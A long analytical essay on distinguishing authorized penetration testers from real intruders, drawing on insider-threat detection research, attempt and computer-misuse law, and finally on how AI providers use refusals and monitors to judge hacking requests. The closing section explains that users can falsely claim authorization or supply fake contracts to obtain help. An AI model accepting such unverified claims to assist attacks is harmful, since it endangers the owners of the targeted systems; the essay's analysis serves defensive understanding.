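In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo describe an experiment at Columbia University in which sixty computer science students each got 15 minutes at an absent coworker's unlocked computer. The malicious group was told to look for anything it could use for financial gain and to hide that it had been there. The benign group had an urgent project to finish after a disk failure, and the neutral group had no particular reason to use the machine. Malicious intent had a significant effect on how the students searched. But the groups differed in task as well as intent.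 The benign group had a project to finish while the malicious group had someone else's files to explore, so the extra searching may reflect the assignment as much as the malice.

Ben Salem and Stolfo also built a detector that caught all the simulated impostors, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. It learned how a computer's owner normally searches and flagged departures from that, on the theory that an impostor doesn't know where things are. But a coworker with an honest reason to use the computer wouldn't know either, nor would a penetration tester on her first day in a client's network.

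### Larger studies on a live network

MITRE repeated its experiment on a larger scale in 2018, when 150 employees working on its premises searched for and collected sensitive information on a live corporate network. In 2021 another 150, working from home because of the pandemic, did the same and also sent the material out of the network.

MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups in the 2021 study. The benign participants sent internal information to a government customer as part of their everyday job. The malicious participants had a nearly identical scenario, but sent the information to a competitor. A "super malicious" group received the same instructions as the malicious one, but consisted of experts in attacking and defending computer systems. Sensors collected more than 10 terabytes of data on the three groups' activity during the week of the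 task and the weeks before and after it. The extra weeks fixed a weakness of the first experiment, in which participants used separate laptops that contained none of their ordinary work.

The malicious employees again searched and collected differently from the benign ones. A comparison with the 2018 data suggested that most warning signs applied both at home and in the office, though most could be detected only by software on the employee's computer. MITRE reports that anomaly detection, software that looks for sensitive data leaving the company, and frameworks designed for outside attackers were "not helpful" for detecting insiders.

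Outsiders can't check how well the better indicators work. MITRE gives them to the heads of insider-risk programs on request, but its public summaries contain no detection or false alarm rates. According to MITRE's *Media & Publications*, the insider threat team keeps most of its technical work unpublished because of its sponsors' sensitivities and to avoid helping adversaries.

The 2021 experiment also had no security experts with benign intent, who would be the most useful group here because a penetration tester has an expert's skills and a lawful purpose. The expert thieves differed from the benign employees in both skill and purpose, so either could explain a difference between those two groups.

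### Evasion, exfiltration and six million sequences

MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) summarizes further analyses of these data that MITRE ran in 2023. The researchers used interviews and questionnaires to identify 24 techniques for exfiltration (removing data from the organization) and 76 for evasion. Evasion techniques included blending the theft into other activity, choosing when to act, converting or relabeling files, using other devices and involving other people. Many of the techniques broke no rule or policy, so a monitor that looks for violations would not flag them.

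Many of the exfiltration techniques showed up in the logs, but the researchers found it difficult to tell malicious use from ordinary use. This is unsurprising, since the benign participants were also sending material out. The recipient's address would distinguish a customer from a competitor, but only for a monitor with information on which recipients the company had approved. MITRE advises organizations to focus on risky activity that precedes exfiltration, and not to treat work outside normal hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme.

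MITRE then tested whether the order of actions helps identify malicious participants. The researchers took 8,000 activities they had already identified as potential signs of risk and formed 5,957,005 different n-grams (ordered runs of *n* items) from them. Only 13 looked potentially useful. MITRE concluded that organizations are unlikely to gain much from detecting particular sequences and should look for combinations of risky activities in any order.

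The search gives some support to that advice, but it can't show that the 13 sequences work, because some of the six million candidates will fit by luck. If none of the candidates were related to malice, a test that wrongly passes one in twenty would pass about 298,000 of them, and a test that wrongly passes one in a million would still pass about six. Suppose that half of 150 participants are malicious and that a sequence unrelated to malice appears in the traces of exactly ten people. The chance that all ten are malicious is about 1 in 1,400, so among 100,000 such sequences, about 70 would appear only in the traces of malicious participants.

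The summary doesn't give the threshold that the 13 had to pass, and it reports no trial on new participants. Such a trial would test whether a sequence fitted the first group by luck, because one that did would usually fail on a second group.

Some of the other 5,956,992 sequences may still be useful. Many long sequences probably occurred in only a few people's traces, too few for any test to show a difference. N-grams usually consist of neighboring items, so they can also miss a revealing order of events when hours of ordinary work separate the steps.

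MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Exfiltration* listed 13 exfiltration techniques. MITRE's 2026 update, *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, lists 13 with 11 sub-techniques, which add up to the 24 in the 2024 summary, and sorts the 76 evasion techniques into 14 types. According to the update, MITRE was still matching the exfiltration techniques to the logs and finding out which traces best indicate malice.

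### From acted theft to penetration testing

The malicious participants in these studies had permission, because their employer ran the experiment and asked them to behave like thieves. A red team is in much the same position. The studies therefore compare people imitating thieves with people doing ordinary work, and a monitor that learned to detect the imitators would probably flag a red team too. A security operations center would classify that alert as a benign trigger, although detecting the imitators counts as a success in the experiment.

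Since every participant was authorized, the results also can't show whether authorization affects behavior. They concern intent, which was partly acted. In *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, Ben Salem and Stolfo defend role-play by citing Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people followed an authority's instructions against their own values. Those experiments give some reason to expect participants to follow the scenario, but less reason to expect them to act like a real thief, who risks prison and has no script. Fear might make a real thief slower and more careful, or make him grab what he can and leave.

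Some of the differences MITRE found would probably shrink in a penetration test. The benign employees had no reason to hide, so signs of evasion separated them from the malicious group. A red team also tries to hide, so splitting the work into many sessions or taking an indirect route to a file would not distinguish it from an intruder.

The difference between taking everything and taking a selection might carry over better to testers and attackers, since many testers stop once they have proved they can get in. But a tester may be told to simulate a large theft, and an attacker may want only a single contract. Testers will also do their organizing and writing, the behavior most typical of MITRE's benign group, on their own laptops, where the client's monitoring software can't record it.

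### Detectors scored on acted or invented attacks

Most researchers lack data as carefully controlled as MITRE's. They usually test detectors on datasets that label some activity as malicious and the rest as benign, and the malicious activity often comes from people who had permission or from a computer program.

In earlier work at MITRE, Maloof and Stephens (2007) built ELICIT, a system meant to catch employees who read documents they can open but don't need for their work. They collected 284 days of traffic on a corporate network, covering more than 3,900 users, and wrote 76 detectors for behavior such as searching for sensitive terms or sending a document to a printer on another floor. A statistical model combined the alerts into a score for each user. The data contained no known theft, so red team members used their own legitimate accounts to act out scenarios based on public espionage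 cases.

ELICIT flagged the actors on 16 of the 19 days when they were "stealing", along with an average of 23 of the 1,548 other users each day. That is a false positive rate of only 1.5%, but on a day with one thief, about one alarm in 28 would be correct. On most days at most companies there would be no thief, so every alarm would be false. Administrative staff without technical roles made up 10% of users but caused 39% of the false alarms, because their jobs involve a lot of activity across many departments.

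Much of ELICIT's information came from outside the trace. It had each user's job description, department and projects, and could compare people with colleagues who did similar work. These records describe an employee's duties, so they work as an imprecise scope record. They were least helpful for staff whose duties have no clear limits.

*SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a more recent detector of the same name, which was used in an exercise organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The detector reads a computer's audit logs and labels programs and data by how trustworthy their source is. It raises an alarm when something from an untrusted source takes an action that would help an attacker, such as changing a password file or sending secrets out. It then traces the connections backward and forward to reconstruct the attack.

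During the exercise, a red team attacked Windows, Linux and FreeBSD machines over two weeks while ordinary work continued on them. On average, more than 99.9% of the recorded events were benign. SLEUTH reconstructed eight attacks and correctly identified 174 of the files, programs and connections involved, missing two. The red team also reported 21 items that SLEUTH had wrongly included in one attack. Hossain and colleagues traced these to testing and administration after the exercise ended, when recording should have been off, and did not count them as errors in their main results.

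SLEUTH did well at finding a few hundred suspicious events among millions of harmless ones, which is what the exercise measured. But every attacker had DARPA's permission, so SLEUTH earned credit for flagging an authorized red team, and the exercise included no unauthorized intruder for comparison. The 21 items give a small hint of how SLEUTH would treat legitimate work on a machine that someone has just attacked.

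The CERT insider threat dataset is synthetic, so it contains no human attackers. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData generated it for another DARPA program. It simulates 500 days of logins, emails, web visits, file use and removable drive use at a large organization, with a few invented insiders. In one scenario, an angry employee uploads documents to Dropbox after layoffs in his group.

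Glasser and Lindauer, who made the dataset, explain in *Bridging the Gap* that they had no comparable real data and chose most of the settings ad hoc. Researchers can use the dataset to test whether a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use USB drives most, but not to learn whether such users are more likely to be thieves, because that depends on what Glasser and Lindauer wrote into the simulation.

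Researchers have nevertheless used the CERT dataset for more than a decade. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are malicious. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 are. The choice greatly affects how useful a detector seems. If a detector catches 98% of malicious users and wrongly flags 2% of the others, 79% of the users it flags in version 4.2 would be malicious, compared with only 6% in version 6.2. Jurišić and Tomičić add that studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider.

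In *Classifier Suites for Insider Threat Detection*, Noever (2019) compared 88 algorithms on version 4.2. The best were over 98% accurate after he rebalanced the data so that each class was equally common. When he instead ranked employees by one warning sign at a time, without rebalancing, 84% to 100% of the top hundred cases were false alarms. Glasser and Lindauer generated the background activity, although Noever describes it as that of real employees.

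Newer data are more realistic. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues insert fictional malicious activity into real users' records in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat defenses* (2025) reports on ChimeraLog, a set of AI-simulated logs that experts rated almost as realistic as a rare real dataset and far more realistic than CERT's.

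Greater realism would give better estimates of how often a detector mistakes ordinary work for theft. It would show whether the detector can tell a tester from an intruder only if the data contained both, with different labels. Neither "benign" nor "attack" suits a hired tester, which is why Yang and colleagues needed benign triggers as a separate category. A detector gets credit for flagging testers if they are labeled as attackers, and its response to them goes unmeasured if they are left out of the dataset.

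### A matched test of testers and intruders

To test this directly, researchers would have to study intent and authorization separately. For intent, they would need matched pairs of traces. They could make two copies of a practice network and recruit two equally experienced people, giving both the same starting account, tools, target and five days. A coin toss would decide their roles. One would be contracted to reach the payroll server, prove they got there and report how. The other would be paid for every payroll record they moved out of the network. Both would lose money if the defenders noticed them, so both would have a reason to hide.

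The intruder in such a pair still has permission, although the payment gives him his own reason to take the data. The organizers should therefore add pairs from real cases. A SOC could match a confirmed intrusion with a confirmed penetration test that began with the same kind of access to a similar network and had a similar target. The confirmation has to come from the client or from investigators. If an analyst inferred the labels from behavior, the experiment would only measure whether the monitor's labels match the analyst's.

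Before the traces go to the monitor, someone outside the research team replaces addresses, host names and account names with neutral ones. Each machine keeps its new name throughout, so the monitor can still follow the actor from one machine to the next. The outsider also removes tool names, watermarks and identifying headers. Maloof and Stephens used such an outsider to replace users' names with pseudonyms and to keep the red team's plans from the researchers. Running the monitor on both the original and the cleaned traces would show how much it relies on labels. A drop from 95% accuracy to 60%, for example, would mean that it relied mostly on them.

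The monitor should also judge traces cut off at the point where the actor first logs in, gains control of the domain or opens the payroll files, because recognizing a thief only after the data is gone is of little use to a defender. No testing firm or attack team should appear in both the training and the test data, because the monitor could learn to recognize their habits. Ben Salem and Stolfo criticize an older, widely used dataset for a related fault. Its "intrusions" were commands that other honest users had typed, so detectors were really learning to tell one user from another.

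The result would help show how much the testers' and intruders' traces differ, as well as how good the monitor is. If a monitor judges traces one at a time and gets about 70% of them right, the total variation distance between the traces of these testers and these intruders is at least about 0.4, allowing for sampling error. A poor result would be less informative, since a better monitor might do better.

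For authorization, the organizers keep the trace fixed and change the scope record. The invented trace of the payroll server could come with four versions of that record, and the monitor must treat each one as true and complete.

| Scope record | Is the login to PAY-02 at 02:26 authorized? |
|---|---|
| Permits the tester to use both accounts on both machines from 01:00 to 05:00 that night | Yes |
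| The same, but excludes PAY-02 | No |
| The same as the first, but for the previous night | No |
| The same as the first, with a new phone number for the client's contact | Yes |

A monitor that ignores the record gives the same answer all four times, so it gets exactly two right. One that uses the record properly changes its answer for the excluded server and the wrong night, and keeps it when only the phone number changes. The organizers can repeat this with hundreds of traces, including noisy attacks that the record permits and quiet, harmless-looking logins that it doesn't. These would reveal a monitor that checks the record but goes by the style of the behavior when the two conflict.

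The last step is to report *precision*, the share of alarms that are right, at base rates a security operations center might face. Matched pairs make half the cases hostile by design, so the precision in the test itself would mislead most buyers. For example, a monitor that flags 80% of the intruders and 10% of the testers would have a precision of about 89% in the test, but a lower one where intruders make up a smaller share of cases.

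| Share of cases that are hostile | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |

Which row applies depends on the organization and on what its analysts have already filtered out. Kaspersky's serious human-driven incidents would belong near the top row, and incidents at a company in the middle of a large test would perhaps belong near the bottom row.

The number of pairs also limits what the test can establish. If a monitor flagged none of the testers in fifty pairs, its true false alarm rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 5% of cases were intruders, more than half of the alarms from a monitor with that rate would be false, even if it caught every intruder. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 testers' traces with no false alarms.

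## How courts infer intent and decide whether access was authorized

A criminal court has to infer intent after the fact from whatever evidence survives, whereas researchers can assign it at random in an experiment. Most serious crimes have two parts, a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). In theft, the act is taking someone else's property and the guilty mind is the dishonest intention to keep it. A traveler who picks up the wrong suitcase at an airport does the act without the guilty mind.

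The law of attempts is the closest legal parallel to a monitor's problem. When police interrupt someone before a crime is complete, the court has to decide what that person was about to do, without evidence such as stolen money.

### A payroll robbery without a payroll

*The Story of Rizzo* (Weisberg, 2015) reconstructs a New York case that still appears in many American casebooks. In January 1927, two police officers in the Bronx noticed a car with four men in it and followed it for a couple of miles. The car stopped at a building site, and Charles Rizzo jumped out and ran inside. The officers arrested all four men and found loaded revolvers on two of them.

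The men had planned to rob a payroll agent named Rao. The officers' observations before the arrest would hardly have proved this, since the car was going perhaps twenty miles an hour. The rest of the case shows the kinds of evidence courts use to infer intent. The men had *prepared*, with guns and a stolen car whose plates one of them had switched that morning. Rizzo tried to *conceal* himself in the building. His earlier *conduct* fitted the plan, because he had gone into a bank and asked a clerk whether Rao had collected the money. According to the New York Times, he had also admitted a *motive*, his dissatisfaction with earning $14 a day. In their *statements* to the police, the other three said they had all agreed to the robbery the night before, while playing cards.

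Much of this could be innocent on its own. Rizzo said he had gone to the bank to ask about his brother, who was a paymaster for the same firm. A person may also run from the police out of fear. Statements can settle such doubts, but they can also be unreliable. Rizzo was bleeding at the police station after an officer hit him with a blackjack, and he later said he could not remember his confession.

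An act can be good evidence of intent and still come too early to count as an attempt. New York's highest court accepted that the four men intended to commit a robbery, but it overturned Rizzo's conviction because they had not found Rao or anyone else with a payroll and so, in its view, had not come near enough to the crime. Weisberg observes that courts can use the act in an attempt case to judge how close the danger was, how likely the crime was to happen, and whether other evidence of intent is believable.

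### An inference the jury may refuse

Sometimes conduct alone is enough for a jury to consider intent. In Counsel Stack's *Gargan v. State* (1968), an Alaska case, a witness saw a man kneeling in front of a washing machine and turning something counterclockwise. The lock on the coin box needed four or five turns of a key. When the witness tried his own key the next morning, the door fell off almost at once. The court held that this testimony alone was enough for a jury to decide whether the man had meant to steal.

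But a judge may not require the jury to draw that inference. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing so "purposely or knowingly", which the state had to prove to convict him as charged. The trial judge told the jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the jurors might have thought they had to find intent once they found a voluntary act, or that Sandstrom had to prove he lacked intent. Either reading would have relieved the state of its duty to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

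The judge could have told the jurors that they *may* infer intent from a person's actions. They could then have weighed the act alongside everything else, including Sandstrom's claim that a personality disorder and alcohol had affected his state of mind.

Detection rules can differ in the same way. A rule that labels any copying of stored passwords "malicious" works like the instruction in *Sandstrom*, because it treats the act as conclusive proof of purpose. A rule that raises the case's priority and leaves the label to an analyst allows the analyst to infer a malicious purpose but doesn't require it.

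### The match and the haystack

For a few decades, New Zealand had a rule that came close to judging people by behavior alone. John Salmond, a legal scholar who later became a judge, proposed it in his textbook *Jurisprudence* in 1902 and applied it in *R v Barker* in 1924. According to the New Zealand Herald (1924), Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him, but the boy's father had seen the letter and the police were waiting. Barker later admitted that he had intended to commit an offense. His lawyer argued that intention is not a crime.

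Salmond's answer, now known as the *unequivocality test* (also called the equivocality test), was that the acts themselves must show a criminal purpose to count as an attempt. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a New Zealand case note, quotes him as saying that the acts must be "sufficient in themselves to declare and proclaim the guilty purpose". Under this test, a confession or other outside evidence of what the person wanted cannot turn an innocent-looking act into an attempt.

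He illustrated the rule with a man who buys a box of matches to burn a haystack. Buying them is not attempted arson, because people buy matches for many reasons. But the man has attempted arson if he carries the matches to the haystack, lights one, and blows it out when he notices somebody watching. This second part of the example resembles an older English case, *R v Taylor*, which an American opinion reproduced by Law.co also cites.

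The legal scholar Glanville Williams varied the example by giving the man a pipe. The man walks up to the haystack, fills the pipe and strikes a match. He may want a smoke, or the pipe may be a cover for arson. Nobody watching can tell, so under Salmond's test he has not committed an attempt. Now suppose that the police arrest him a second before he sets the fire, he confesses that he meant to burn the stack, and everyone believes him. Under the test he is still not guilty of an attempt, because the confession is not part of the act.

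Courts have had to consider whether a haystack fire was set deliberately or started by a smoker's pipe. Conisbrough and Denaby History's *Setting Fire to a Stack* reproduces a report of a case against three defendants in an English colliery village. A boy had seen one of them light a pipe in the field before the stack burned, and the prosecutor conceded at the outset that he could not show the fire was intentional. In another old case, published by Herts Past Policing, a man said he had put his pipe down beside a stack, fallen asleep and woken to find it alight, but the jury convicted him. Both stacks burned, so neither case was about an attempt, but the prosecutor in the first evidently found the pipe explanation plausible, while the jury in the second did not.

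The example of the lone match has another limitation, which Williams's objection doesn't address. Even when an act makes its purpose obvious, it doesn't show whether the person had permission, since the farmer may have asked the man to burn a rotten stack. A penetration tester who copies passwords to take over a domain would meet Salmond's test as easily as a thief would.

### How New Zealand abandoned the test

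In *R v Yelds* (1928), the Court of Appeal made the rule harder to satisfy by adding that the accused must have "started out" to commit the offense. Salmond had offered his test as a way to decide whether an act was close enough to the crime, but after *Yelds*, prosecutors had to show both closeness and an unambiguous act.

In *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955), a man had climbed into somebody else's car and admitted that he meant to steal its battery. The court held that this was not attempted theft, since getting into a car is open to other explanations. The headnote in the New Zealand Law Reports states the rule as "No Conviction if Overt Act Equivocal". The judge, F. B. Adams, called the state of the law "rather curious", and the case note calls it absurd.

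Jacobs (2011), in *Crossing the Line into Crime*, collects the objections to the test. Very few acts are unambiguous without some knowledge of the person's intention, so the test leaves little to punish. It also makes confessions nearly useless. And somebody could take the last step toward a crime without meeting the test, as when a poisoner hands over a cup of tea and appears to be offering hospitality.

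Jacobs also notes that the test was easy to apply and often marked the point at which police would step in if they had no other evidence. That makes it more sensible as advice to an observer than as a rule for a court. An officer who sees only a man, a pipe and a haystack has good reason to be unsure of the man's intent, but a court that also has his confession has no reason to ignore it.

Parliament removed the test when it passed the Crimes Act 1961. Under section 72(3), an act can be an attempt if it is "immediately or proximately connected" with the offense, even if no act unequivocally showed the intent.

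Convictions for attempt were still hard to obtain at first. *Criminal Attempts* (Briggs, 2018) describes *R v Wilcox* (1982), in which a group bought balaclavas and air rifles, loaded the rifles and set off to rob a post office three miles away. The police, who knew of the plan, stopped their car a mile short of it. The Court of Appeal treated the men's intent and how close they had come to the robbery as separate questions, and held that they were still preparing. In *R v Harpur* (2010), it decided that *Wilcox* had been wrong on its facts and that judges should consider intent and conduct together.

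The Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Johnston v R* (2016). A householder had found Johnston in the back garden, a few meters from a detached room where the householder's teenage daughter slept. Johnston was charged with attempted sexual violation but said he had come to burgle the house, and his position in the garden fitted either explanation. The prosecution relied on his previous convictions for sexual violation and on witnesses he had told about his plans. Finn (2017), in *Johnston v R*, reports that the court found it "unworkable" to judge the acts while ignoring evidence of their aim, because that would bring back the test Parliament had abolished.

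The court therefore relied on other evidence to learn why he was standing there. Previous convictions, one such kind of evidence, work somewhat like a base rate, but they can also persuade a jury to convict a man for his past. New Zealand judges may admit them only if their value as evidence outweighs the risk of unfair prejudice. Briggs warns more generally that, with strong enough evidence of intention, a skilled advocate could make almost any conduct look guilty.

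### "Strongly corroborative" acts

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws completed in 1962, falls between Salmond's position and a rule that would punish intention with hardly any act. The text in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt* requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. A step is substantial only if it is "strongly corroborative" of the person's criminal purpose.

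An act can corroborate a purpose without proving it. Suppose, as before, that someone planning a burglary is ten times as likely to do a certain act as anyone else, and that only 5% of people in that situation are planning one. The act alone raises the probability of a burglary plan from 5% to 34%. If the suspect's messages had already raised it to 80%, the same act would raise it to about 98%, provided that the messages and the act are independent evidence. Salmond's test would reject the act in both cases because people also do it for other reasons, but the Code lets a jury use it in the second case.

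The Code also lists examples that may be sufficient, including lying in wait, searching for the intended victim, and reconnoitering the place. Rizzo's gang spent the day searching for its victim, so under the Code a jury could probably have convicted him. According to the commentary quoted in *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the drafters thought the law should focus on "the actor's disposition" more than on how dangerous the conduct was. Lumen Learning's criminal law textbook still lists a version of Salmond's test among the four tests that American jurisdictions use.

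Paul (2014), in *Embarking on a Crime*, argues that the act matters as more than evidence of intent, so even a perfect record of someone's thoughts would not make it unnecessary. Her example, taken from the philosopher Gideon Yaffe, is a bank robber who eats an extra bowl of cereal to be strong enough for the robbery. Yaffe's view is that the breakfast may already be part of an attempt, but that there will always be reasonable doubt about the intention behind it. Paul replies that even if the robber confesses and removes the doubt, he has not attempted a robbery by eating cereal, because he has done too little and can still change his mind.

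Her argument seems right for punishment but has less force for monitoring. It may be reasonable to detect a planned intrusion early and respond by watching more closely, without accusing anybody.

### Burglary tools

Legislatures can also make preparation a crime. Briggs notes that New Zealand has an offense of possessing an instrument for burglary. Iowa's version covers any key, tool, instrument or device that a person possesses with intent to use it in a burglary. A locksmith and a burglar can carry the same picks, so whether possession is a crime depends almost entirely on intent. Prosecutors usually prove intent from circumstances such as the hour, a mask, a false explanation or a nearby house with a damaged lock.

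The UK's Computer Misuse Act has a counterpart for software. Section 3A makes it an offense to obtain a program intending to use it for one of the Act's main offenses, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. A tester who downloads nmap for a job lacks that intention. People who publish testing tools are less clearly outside the section, because they can be fairly sure that some of those who download the tools will be criminals.

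### Permission under American computer law

In hacking cases, the parties usually argue about whether the defendant had permission, and seldom about whether the defendant meant to get in. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. Courts disagreed for years on whether employees commit this crime when they open files they are allowed to access, but for a forbidden reason.

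The Supreme Court settled that question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login and was allowed to use the database for police work, but he knew this search broke his department's rules. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. That phrase covers people who obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. The court described this as a "gates-up-or-down" question.

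Under the decision, the payroll employee who opens salary files to sell them doesn't commit a CFAA offense by opening them if his job lets him do so, though selling them may break other laws. The decision also makes authorization somewhat easier to assess through monitoring, because a system can record what each account is allowed to access but not why someone accessed it.

But the court expressly left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a rule in a contract or policy. This matters to testers because many of their limits are written down but not enforced by software. For example, a contract might bar a tester from one folder on a server she may otherwise search, even though the software doesn't block her from opening it.

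Lower courts have since leaned toward asking whether someone got past a technical barrier. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), an employee at home with Covid gave a colleague her password so that the colleague could log in to her work computer, which company policy forbade. A federal appeals court held that a current employee who breaks such a policy does not violate the CFAA if nobody has hacked through a technical barrier.

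### Knowing that the access is unauthorized

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 puts more weight on what the person knew. Its basic offense requires that the person causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, that the access is unauthorized, and that the person knows this at the time. Access is unauthorized if the person isn't entitled to control access of that kind and doesn't have consent from anyone who is.

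Because of the third element, a tester who honestly but mistakenly believes that her client owns a server does not commit the basic offense by logging in to it. The server's owner has not consented, but the statute also requires the prosecution to prove that the tester knew she lacked permission. The tester who fell asleep while her password script ran past midnight on Friday would have a good defense on the same ground, since she started it while she had permission and expected to stop it in time.

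British courts have put less weight on whether a user's login can open the data. In a 1999 case, the House of Lords considered Joan Ojomo, an American Express credit analyst whose login could open every customer's account but whose job covered only the accounts assigned to her. She opened others and passed on details that accomplices used to forge cards. The Lords held that this access was unauthorized, because permission to see some data is not permission to see other data of the same kind. An American court would first have to decide whether an employer's instruction can make access unauthorized when the employee's login allows it.

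Neither statute contains a general exemption for people who mean well. In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In the United States, protection for uninvited researchers has come from prosecution policy rather than legislation. In May 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases when the evidence shows that a person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Under its definition, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Somebody who finds a flaw and demands money from the owner to keep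 quiet does not qualify.

This makes intent relevant again, because a good purpose can spare a researcher from federal prosecution even if he had no permission. A prosecutor can also wait to see whether the researcher reports the flaw, while an analyst may see only the test.

The policy is weaker than a law because it gives defendants no enforceable rights, a later administration can change it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or a company that wants to sue.

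The same policy also addresses the question *Van Buren* left open. It lets federal prosecutors charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if the computer is divided into areas by code or configuration, not merely by terms of service or an employee handbook.

### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

A dispute in Iowa shows how authorization can fail even when everyone can read the document meant to grant it. The state's judicial branch had hired Coalfire, a Colorado security company, to test its defenses, including the physical security of its buildings. Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel and set off the alarm.

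When sheriff's deputies arrived, the two men showed them a letter of authorization with the phone numbers of state court officials. The deputies called, got confirmation, and were satisfied. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and said that the courthouse belonged to the county, that the state had no power to authorize a break-in, and that he had approved nothing. The deputies arrested both men, who spent the night in jail. Prosecutors charged them with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools.

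Like a good security operations center, the deputies had compared the event with a scope record and phoned the people named in it. The record and the officials were real, but there was disagreement about whether those officials were "entitled to give" the permission. A more detailed log or a faster phone call could not have resolved that.

The state and the testers also disagreed about what the state had agreed to. Its court administrators acknowledged that they had hired Coalfire to test access to the courts' records but said they had not intended or expected anyone to force a way into a building. The testers understood the contract to allow them to pick locks. The county denied that the contract was valid authorization at all.

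Intent was much clearer. Burglary in Iowa requires entering without any right, license or privilege, and intending to commit a felony, an assault or a theft inside. Even if the sheriff was right about who controlled the courthouse, the letter was strong evidence that the men had not come to steal. Their behavior helped them less. Leonard later cited surveillance video of them crouching on a balcony as the deputies came in. In an ordinary burglary case a prosecutor would call that concealment, but testers who want to see how guards respond also have a reason to hide.

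Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, which did not require a plan to steal, and dropped them in January 2020. DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff, alleging wrongful arrest and defamation. In January 2026, days before the trial, the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the state could authorize a break-in at a county courthouse.

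### What a court can do that a monitor cannot

A court has months or years to decide a case like this, and by then most of the useful evidence exists. In the invented payroll case, a judge would know whether the archive had appeared in a report to the client or been put up for sale.

A court can also subpoena documents, which could include the contract, the emails about its scope, and the extension that was still in somebody's inbox on Friday night. The accused can explain a suspicious act, and a prosecutor can cross-examine them on the explanation. The accused can also stay silent, and an American jury is not allowed to hold that against them. A security analyst is not bound by this rule and will usually grow more suspicious if an account's owner does not answer the phone.

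The standard of proof differs even more. With the figures in the earlier example, an analyst should phone the account's owner when the probability of an attack reaches 2%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, then by the formula for a monitor's threshold, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Courts refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and many judges would want a threshold above 91%.

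An arrest is the decision in a criminal case that most resembles a monitor's. In the United States, police need only *probable cause* to make one, which is well short of proof, and they often have minutes to decide. In *Rizzo*, the judges praised the officers' "excellent work" in preventing a robbery, even though they freed the defendant because the evidence did not amount to an attempt.

This gap also makes court outcomes poor labels for training or testing a detector. A conviction is fairly good evidence that access was unauthorized, but an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution couldn't prove what the person knew. Dropped charges can be even weaker evidence that access was authorized. Labeling the Iowa case "authorized" because the charges were dropped would record a finding that no court made.

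## Claims of authorization made to and by AI models

When a user asks an AI model for help attacking a server, the company that sells access to the model has less evidence than a court would have, and much less time. It has to use software to decide within seconds whether the model may answer.

The company, or *provider*, is also in a different position from a security operations center (SOC). A SOC works for the organization whose machines are under attack, so its analysts can phone someone who knows whether the activity was allowed. The provider's customer may be the attacker, who could lie if asked whether he has permission.

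### What a provider can see

A provider's misuse monitor can read a user's prompts, the model's replies, its *tool calls* (the commands it sends to other programs) and the account's history. In some ways this is a richer trace than a SOC has. If a model had carried out the ten steps on the payroll network, its provider would also have the instruction that started them, and perhaps a draft of the report at the end.

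The provider usually has neither the contract nor the consent of the target's owner. A user can paste a contract into the prompt, but the model could have written a convincing fake. The target may also be unclear, because different companies use the same internal network addresses. For example, 10.0.0.5 could be a machine in any of thousands of offices.

OpenAI writes in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access to its models' hacking abilities requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized. A prompt often contains evidence about which systems are being targeted, but usually only the user's word that the work is authorized.

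### Refusals, classifiers and account review

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. The request's only claim of authorization is the word "my", which might come from a developer who wants to fix the code or a thief who has stolen it.

Providers have three main ways to handle such a request. The first is *refusal training*, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This works best when the request is plainly malicious, such as one to steal credentials. When the request is ambiguous, a model that has only the text must treat the developer and the thief alike, just as any monitor must give identical traces the same verdict.

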